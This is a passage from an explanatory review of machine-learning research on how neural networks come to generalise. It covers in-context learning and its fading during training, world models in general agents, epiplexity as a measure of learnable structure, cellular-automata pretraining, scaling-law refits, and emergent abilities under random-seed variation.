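Here the network learns a general solution first and a specialised one later, whereas in grokking it memorises before it finds the general rule. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a statistical reason, using artificial documents that each draw on a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary, so with D topics and K words the specialised solution has DK numbers to learn. After N documents of T words each, its loss is about DK/(2NT) above its final level. With 100 topics, 1,000 words and 10 million words of training text, the excess is 0.005. Doubling the number of topics doubles the text needed to reach the same level. A general solution infers word frequencies from the document at hand and doesn't need to learn these lists, so with enough topics the network learns it first.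 The general solution lasts until the specialised one becomes accurate enough to replace it, which takes longer when there are more topics.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) was the first detailed report that in-context learning can fade during training. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. With much longer training, in-context learning slowly disappeared while the training loss kept falling. It disappeared even though the input always contained an example that gave the answer, so in-context learning was enough to solve every training problem.

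Nguyen and Reddy explain how this is possible. Once the lookup circuit works, little loss remains and memorising becomes extremely slow, but it does not stop. As the stored answers improve, the lookup circuit does less to reduce the loss, and weight decay shrinks it. In their model, the lookup circuit fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on it than on the memorising circuit.

The solution that replaces in-context learning can be partly general. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that it was a hybrid that used both stored answers and the input. The hybrid shared parts with the in-context circuit it replaced, and in their set-up in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning lasted.

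The training loss doesn't reveal the fading, because it can keep falling while a network trained on too few tasks gets worse at new ones. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The training loss fell steadily with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 and fell throughout with 100.

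### What success at many goals requires

The experiments show that variety can make a network stop memorising. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. This world model estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state completely and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success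 must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent must pull it 100 times, aiming for either at most k openings or more than k, and declare which with its first action. If k is 50, a competent agent aims for more than 50 openings, and if k is 90, it aims for at most 90. An observer who raises k one step at a time will see a perfect agent switch at 70, which reveals the probability of 0.7. An agent that had learned nothing about the lever would have no way to know where to switch.

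For a true probability p, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.022 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. When Richens and colleagues applied the method to trained agents, the average error fell roughly in line with the formula, and they recovered accurate models even from agents that did not meet the theorem's assumption of competence.

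*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences each, are enough.

The theorem has limits even where its assumptions hold. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that is perfect only at goals one step ahead. An agent may also treat a rare event as impossible. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 1,001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself.

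The theorem is also about information in the agent's behaviour, and it does not establish whether the agent stores a model in a recognisable form or uses one to plan. A huge table of correct actions for every goal would satisfy it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators, so the theorem does not show that agents need all of these.

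The theorem's most important limitation for the question of general capability is that all the goals belong to one environment. An agent that could reach any position on a chessboard would contain a model of chess but might know nothing else. The theorem also covers only what a competent agent must have learned, not whether training on many goals will produce one.

### Counting tasks in ordinary text

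The regression experiments are similarly limited because the "new" tasks were new slopes from the same distribution, so even a network past the threshold has learned only a narrow solution. To apply the threshold to language models, researchers would have to count the tasks in a collection of text, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks.

The artificial experiments avoid this problem by defining a task in advance, but their definitions differ so much that the numbers are hard to compare.

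| Experiment | What counts as one task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | Eight slopes | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | Eight slopes | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | One item and its label | About 10,000 |
| Gibson and colleagues | A table of 100 probabilities | About 94 and about 7,000 |

In text, it is unclear what counts as one task. Translation from English to French could count as one task, or as thousands if legal contracts and love letters are different tasks. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) measures variety by the categories that linguists have identified in language instead of counting tasks. This measure is more precise, but it applies only to language.

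Tasks in text also differ greatly in how often they appear, whereas most of these experiments made every task equally common. Nguyen and Reddy's theory implies that a long tail of rare items favours in-context learning, because the network never finishes memorising them. A corpus with a few common tasks and very many rare ones might therefore favour in-context learning more than its number of tasks alone would suggest.

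*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the directions in which tasks vary. If each training task is a regression that uses only the first slope or only the second, a task that uses both never appears, however many tasks there are. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, training on diverse enough tasks lets a network solve tasks in regions where the training data had none, and reports similar results with a GPT-2 transformer. The network first learns what the tasks have in common, then learns their differences much faster. Many tasks in text also share parts. If language works the same way, the number of tasks may matter less than whether they share parts that a network can reuse.

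## What kind of structure must the training data contain?

Training on many tasks doesn't help if they contain nothing worth learning. Two extreme collections of text show why. In the first, every page repeats the letter A. A network learns to predict the next A within a few steps and then has nothing left to learn. In the second, every character is random. The network can only guess at fresh pages, and if the pages repeat, it can only memorise them. Neither collection teaches the network anything it could use elsewhere, so useful data must lie somewhere between pure repetition and pure randomness.

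### Why the older measures of information do not help

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome with the best possible code. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A short program can print a million As, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips usually has to contain those results. Both measures are highest for random text because they count noise and patterns together.

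Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity also don't account for how much computation it takes to find structure in data. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed, of 256 bits for example, into a much longer string. The entropy of a million-bit output is still at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is only a little higher, since the seed and the generator's code are enough to reproduce it. But if the generator is secure, no practical program, including a neural network, can tell its output from coin flips.

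AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, shows the opposite problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that AlphaZero's learning algorithm is also short. A deterministic computation cannot add a meaningful amount of information by either measure, so both imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its network, with tens of millions of weights, played better than any human.

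### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose to measure only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and they call this quantity epiplexity. Their definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Recording the data with the help of P takes two parts: the program itself, which has length |P|, and the details that the program fails to predict, which take log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total as small as possible:

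P* minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The length of this best program is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], is the expected number of bits needed to encode the remaining details. It measures the part of the data that looks random to a learner with this much time.

Here is an invented example, with a million bits of data and three programs that are all fast enough.

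| Program | Length (bits) | Unpredicted details (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every bit | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Contains the main regularities | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Also contains many rare patterns | 500,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |

The second program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000. The third predicts better, but its extra length adds more bits than the better predictions save.

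Both extreme collections of text have low epiplexity because a very short program is best for each. So does the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that almost all of its information counts as time-bounded entropy, because any program that could recover the seed would be too slow. They can prove much less about data with high epiplexity. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but they estimate much faster growth for real text.

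### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. Their rough method needs only the loss curve from a training run in which every example is new. Suppose the loss after t tokens, in bits per token, is

3 + 5e^(−t/τ)

The loss starts at 8 and falls towards 3, and τ determines how long this takes. The area under the curve and above the final loss is

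∫₀^∞ 5e^(−t/τ) dt = 5τ

If the only regularity is a trivial pattern, τ might be 10 tokens, which gives an area of 50 bits. If the network keeps learning new regularities for a long time, τ might be 10 million tokens, which gives an area of 50 million bits. The final loss is the same in both runs, so it would not distinguish them. With random data, the curve is flat and the area is zero.

The area is an estimate of how much information the weights have absorbed. Recording a token takes more bits when the network predicts it badly. The difference between the bits needed when the network first trained on a token and the bits needed with the finished network reflects something the network had not yet learned. The area is the sum of these differences.

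This works only if slow learning means there was a lot to learn. A badly chosen step size also slows learning, so Finzi and colleagues tune the training settings first. Parity is a harder case. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, the rule takes only about 15 bits to specify, so the epiplexity is small. But if the loss stays at 1 bit for 100,000 examples before it drops to zero, the area under the loss curve is 100,000 bits. The area therefore depends on how hard the structure was for the network to find, as well as how much of it there was.

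Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. They add up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each step. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

### Simple rules that produce complicated data

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the new value for each pattern, so a rule can be written in eight bits and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

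Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under a fixed rule. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks learned almost at once. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the networks made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and the loss on it kept falling slowly throughout training. Of the three rules, only rule 54 had high epiplexity.

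The result also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the state after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the state every four steps. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so they didn't need a large collection of facts about shapes and collisions. Finzi and colleagues think such a drop is unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in ordinary data.

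### Text compared with images

To compare natural data, Finzi and colleagues trained networks with up to 160 million weights on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

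They also made estimates for much larger datasets from published formulas for how loss falls with more data. For a network so large that only the data limits it, the loss after D tokens is about E + (D₀/D)^β, where E is the lowest loss it could reach and D₀ and β are constants for that kind of data. The area above the final loss is then

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

The table gives the result for a trillion tokens, calculated from the constants that Finzi and colleagues list.

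| Data | β | D₀ (millions of tokens) | Epiplexity (billions of bits) | Share of all information (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1,490 | 90 | 3.3 |
| Images, 32 × 32 compressed codes | 0.560 | 163 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Video, compressed codes | 0.718 | 179 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Images, 32 × 32 raw pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 | 5 | 0.2 |

By this estimate, text contains about 18 times as much learnable structure per token as raw pixels. Compressing the images first nearly triples their score, probably because it removes detail the network could never have predicted. The constants for text come from a different study than those for images and video, so small differences in the table mean little.

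The ranking fits the common observation that training on text improves performance on a wider range of tasks than training on images. However, most tests of general capability use text, which favours networks trained on it. The estimate also counts facts as well as methods, because storing a telephone number that recurs in the training text lowers the loss.

### The same games in a different order

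The order in which we read data does not change its Shannon entropy, but it can change what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position before the moves. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but working out likely moves from the final position requires a better grasp of how games develop. The position-first format was harder to predict, and it also had higher epiplexity, except when the networks had very little computing power.

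They then trained networks of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well on difficult chess puzzles. The second task was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, choosing from nine possible answers. The position-first network was significantly more accurate at this, even though its earlier training loss had been worse.

The format of the tests may explain part of this, since the judging task began with a position, as the position-first games did. But the puzzles consisted of moves, which should have favoured the moves-first network, and it gained no advantage on them.

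Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because epiplexity measures how much structure a network has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for another task. For example, chess games came second in their ranking, well above images, but a network that has learned only chess is still narrow.

### Which cellular automata transfer best?

Cellular automata are useful for testing transfer because they share no subject matter with the new tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2 networks on a range of elementary rules, one rule per network. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers for three other tasks. Two were puzzles in which coloured shapes changed according to a pattern, and the third was predicting strong chess players' moves.

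The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do from a random start. Class I settles into a uniform state, Class II repeats, Class III is chaotic, and Class IV produces complex structures. Almost every network eventually became nearly perfect at the puzzles, so the researchers measured how quickly each one reached 80 per cent accuracy. Networks trained on chaotic and complex rules were faster on average than those trained on uniform and repeating ones. Networks trained on Class IV rules were the best at chess. Some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder puzzles and on chess, perhaps because their output was too close to noise.

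Finzi and colleagues cite this result as support for epiplexity, but the networks in this experiment saw every step of the automaton. To predict the next step, they needed only the eight-bit rule and the current row, whichever class the rule belonged to, so the epiplexity of that task is low for all 256 rules. Networks trained to predict one step ahead even transferred better than those trained to predict five.

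The networks do not seem to have learned only the short rule. Those trained on more complex data attended more to the previous ten rows, although these rows contained nothing they needed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues suggest that this way of combining information over time transferred to the other tasks. If so, the transfer came from the roundabout way the networks solved the problem, and a measure of the data alone could not have predicted it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues also conjecture that intelligence may require only exposure to complexity, but faster learning on two kinds of puzzle and better guesses at chess moves are far too little evidence for that.

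### Cellular automata before language

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on cellular automata transfers to language. Their automata run on a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from its neighbourhood. Every training sequence uses a new random network and therefore a new rule. To predict how the grid will change, the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence, because there are so many rules that memorising them is impractical.

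The researchers cut each grid into blocks of four cells and treated each of the 10⁴ = 10,000 possible blocks as one token. They kept only sequences that gzip, a standard compression program, could not shrink to less than half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones. They trained the model on 164 million of these tokens, then gave it new input and output layers and pretrained it on text as usual.

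Lee and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, the automata usually lowered perplexity on new text by up to 6 per cent, or about 0.06 in loss, though one of the smallest models improved by 8.6 per cent. The models also needed up to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the automata tokens, to match the final perplexity of a model trained only on text. On one collection of educational web pages, both gains were larger for the model with 3 billion weights than for one with 1.6 billion.

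Training first on automata also worked better than training first on real text. Lee and colleagues gave another model 1.6 billion tokens of text in the first stage, almost ten times as much data as the automata model received, and let it keep its trained input and output layers. The automata model still ended with 5 per cent better perplexity and learned 1.4 times as fast. They suggest that early training on text mostly teaches a network shallow patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, whereas each automaton requires it to infer a rule.

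The effect on reasoning tests was mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32) rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. The improvement on HumanEval, a programming test, was too small to distinguish from chance. Models that predict text better therefore do not reliably reason better, at least at this size. Lee and colleagues have not tested whether a head start of this kind would still matter after training on the trillions of tokens used for large commercial models.

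### What carried over

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network to random values before the language stage to find out which weights were responsible. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. Resetting the small networks that process each token separately mattered much less, and on web text the model did better without what they had learned from the automata.

This makes sense if attention learned a general way to use earlier parts of a sequence, while the other layers stored details about grids. Lee and colleagues found a likely component of that skill in induction heads. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. The automata models had 22 times as many heads that could do the matching step as untrained models.

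But an untrained model is a weak comparison, because models trained on text develop induction heads too. Training on the automata may have produced them sooner, which would help explain the faster learning. Lee and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the first stage only left the weights at a better scale for training. They found that starting weights that imitated some of the statistics of trained ones helped less.

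The best automata also depended on the text the model trained on next. The least compressible sequences worked best for web text. For computer code, the best were those that gzip reduced to 30 to 40 per cent of their size, close to the 32 per cent it achieves on the code itself. With two states per cell, the benefit kept growing as more automata data was added, but with ten or more states it peaked at a moderate amount.

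### Structure in layers

Text has structure at several levels. Letters form words, words form phrases, and phrases form arguments or stories. The random hierarchy model is an artificial language that formalizes this structure. It starts with a class, such as one of ten topics, and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each symbol with another pair, and repeats this for L layers. Every symbol has m possible replacements, which act as synonyms. The replacement rules are random but stay the same for every example. A network receives only the final row of symbols and has to predict the class.

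A pair in the bottom row is weakly correlated with the class, because some classes happen to produce it more often than others. Pairs that are synonyms have the same correlation, which allows a network to group them. Each extra layer weakens the correlation by a factor of about √m. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each layer multiplies the number of examples needed by m. With C classes, the total is roughly

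C · m^L

For ten classes, eight synonyms and three layers, this is 5,120 examples, out of about 21 million possible strings. A fourth layer raises the number of examples to 40,960, out of about 350 trillion strings. Each layer doubles the string's length, so the number of examples grows as the cube of the length, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

The network has to learn the bottom rules first. Once it treats synonyms as the same symbol, it faces a problem with one fewer layer, for which it already has more than enough examples. The order is the same when a network generates strings instead of classifying them, but then each higher layer needs more data than the one below. With a moderate amount of data, the network produces strings whose neighbouring parts fit together but that make no sense as a whole.

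In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) uses layered grammars of this kind to study diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. He shows that the number of examples these models need grows only as a power of the size of the data. Layers might also help with transfer, since texts on very different subjects share the same spelling and grammar, which a network needs to learn only once.

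A layered grammar is not enough, because it can lack the correlations that guide learning. Suppose there are only two symbols, and that 0 becomes 00 or 11 while 1 becomes 01 or 10. The class is then the parity of the bottom row, and those correlations disappear. The formula above holds only because random rules almost always leave some correlation between the parts and the whole.

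## What does scale add, and why do identical training set-ups end differently?

A network learns little from well-structured data if it is too small to store the structure or trains too briefly to find it. Adding weights and training text lowers the loss so regularly that researchers can describe the effect with a formula, called a scaling law. But the formula predicts only the average loss, not which abilities a network will gain. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, may gain different abilities.

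### The scaling law

The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 transformers, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

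The 2022 constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants differed from the originals by far more than chance would explain. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the error arose because their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.

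The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per weight.

| | 2022 constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| Loss from too few weights | 0.085 | 0.081 |
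| Loss from too little data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

With the new constants, ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would reduce the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89. That would take about 100 times as much computing power, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of data.

The correction matters more for deciding how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. If an engineer adds 1 per cent more weights and uses 1 per cent less data, the second term falls by about α per cent and the third rises by about β per cent. The best balance is therefore where α times the second term equals β times the third. For Chinchilla, both products are 0.028 with the new constants, so 20 tokens per weight is about right. With the old constants they are 0.029 and 0.041, which would mean the model should have had more data. Besiroglu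 and colleagues calculate that the old constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicts the other two methods in the 2022 paper and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Hoffmann and colleagues also claimed to know the exponent for the best model size to within 0.001, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-analysed the published figure and found a range of about 0.045. It also confirmed the main conclusion, that weights and data should grow at about the same rate. Both re-analyses depend on the 2022 results, so they check the fitting but not the experiments.

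The law predicts the average loss over all the text, which can hide large changes in particular abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a network's loss on these tokens falls from 5 to 0. The network has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00005.

### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of many such small steps. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method of calculation, and a network either has it or does not. Text requires some quanta much more often than others, and the k-th most common is useful for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If networks learn the most common quanta first, the loss that remains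 after n quanta comes from all the rarer ones:

L_n − L_∞ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

For example, suppose α is 1, and the loss on a prediction is 0 if the network has learned the quantum that prediction needs and 1 if it hasn't. The first quantum is needed for 61 per cent of predictions, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. The average loss is 0.058 after ten quanta and 0.006 after a hundred. Learning the hundredth quantum lowers the average loss by 0.00006, which would be too small to see on a graph, but a user who needs that skill would see it appear all at once.

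If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), as in the scaling law. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each quantum, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), because it takes much more text to supply enough examples of rare quanta. The exponent for data, β, should therefore be α/(α + 1). With the 2022 value of α, this predicts a β of 0.25, not far from the 0.285 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. With the re-estimated α, it predicts 0.26, but the re-estimated β is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The correction is therefore evidence against this simple version of the model, though quanta may well differ in how many weights or examples they need.

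Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks, each with its own set of 3 relevant bits out of 100. Extra bits in the input told the network which task to do, and the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. For each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came roughly in order of how common the tasks were, most common first, and the average loss fell smoothly.

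They built that data to fit the theory, and their evidence from language models is more tentative. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of text for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The loss dropped at one model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes, perhaps because predicting those tokens requires many quanta. With that explanation, both sudden and gradual improvement fit the theory, which makes it hard to refute. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

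If Michaud and colleagues are roughly right, the loss curve is poor evidence of general capability. A network that learned thousands of unrelated facts and tricks could follow the same curve as one that learned a few procedures useful everywhere.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of the paper's examples is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

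Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without that change. A model's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that its design is unsuitable.

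Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that measures such as exact match jump while underlying measures, such as the probability of each token, improve smoothly. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

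| Chance of getting each digit right (per cent) | Chance of getting all five right (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 70 | 17 |
| 90 | 59 |
| 98 | 90 |

Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that a lack of partial credit cannot fully explain the jumps, since some occur on multiple-choice tasks. They also could not use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise.

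Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

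They repeated the exam tests with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance until the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but this did not mean that the model knew more, because a model that is guessing can lower its score just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that is always completely confident and right a quarter of the time scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

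This is good evidence that the choice of metric does not explain every case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the improvement as abrupt, but Du and colleagues report that scores climbed gradually past the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds.

A single score can also combine abilities that appear at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers to follow several interrupted number sequences, each with its own label. The networks learned to continue a resumed sequence well before they could use the label to identify which sequence was resuming. Similarly, a language model learned to continue a translation before it could start one.

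Some of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues would call a sudden jump in a benchmark score emergence only if the network had also formed a new and more compact internal description of the problem. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks LLMs' abilities are emergent because they arise from many simple parts acting together and nobody can derive them from those parts. Krakauer and colleagues' condition is more useful for judging general capability, since a jump can come from a narrow skill as easily as from a general procedure.

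### Hundreds of runs that differ only by chance

Most of these studies trained one model at each size, so they could not measure how much of a jump was luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

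In the main experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, the networks wrote the answer backwards, and markers showed which digits belonged together. Each size of network had 200 runs. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not.

As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Suppose failed runs score 2 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the mean score of all runs rises from 37 to 55 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 2 to 90 per cent.

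A researcher who trains one network at each of these two sizes has a 36 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like an emergent ability. There is a 16 per cent chance of the reverse, which would suggest that the larger size is harmful. In the other 48 per cent of cases, size seems to make no difference. Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in real runs. On a task of counting from one number to another, performance jumped suddenly with one seed as the network grew, but followed a nearly straight line with another.

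Chance matters, but a network also needs a minimum size to learn the general procedure. Highly successful runs on addition first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (parallel units of attention) in each layer. In the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but never succeeded on sequences twice as long, however wide the networks were, as we would expect if the general procedure needs more than one layer. In a range of sizes above the minimum, networks could learn the procedure but often did not.

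As the networks became wider, their mean score fell and then rose again, a pattern that would be hard to interpret from single runs. Among successful runs, the mean score rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a change in how often runs succeeded.

Exact-match scoring does not fully explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also recorded the largest single-token loss in each answer, a continuous measure, and the addition runs still formed two groups. The counting failures were more spread out on this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis had left 8 per cent of the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, unexplained.

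### Which rule a network learns

The addition experiment compares networks that succeed with networks that fail, but sometimes both groups learn a rule. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For a simple sentence, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right answer. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All the question examples in training fitted both rules, but the networks also had to copy other sentences, which provided some indirect evidence about grammar.

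With three layers, most networks scored around 70 per cent on new sentences that distinguished the rules, so they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0, having fully learned the wrong rule. The larger networks were more systematic, but size did not guarantee that they would learn the rule that carries over to new sentences. Even when all the sentences for copying favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the other one.

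The networks' inductive bias evidently favoured the correct rule usually but not always. The rule each network learned depended on chance, as it did near the threshold in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments.

### Does chance matter in large models?

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a partial substitute. They copied Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion weights, and reset only the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They made 80 such copies and trained all the weights of each one further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

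When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the training mixture, some copies scored close to 0 and the others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies scored close to 0, and with more than 20 per cent, every copy roughly matched or beat guessing. A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion weights, consistently reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and it was very unlikely to be accidental according to a statistical test.

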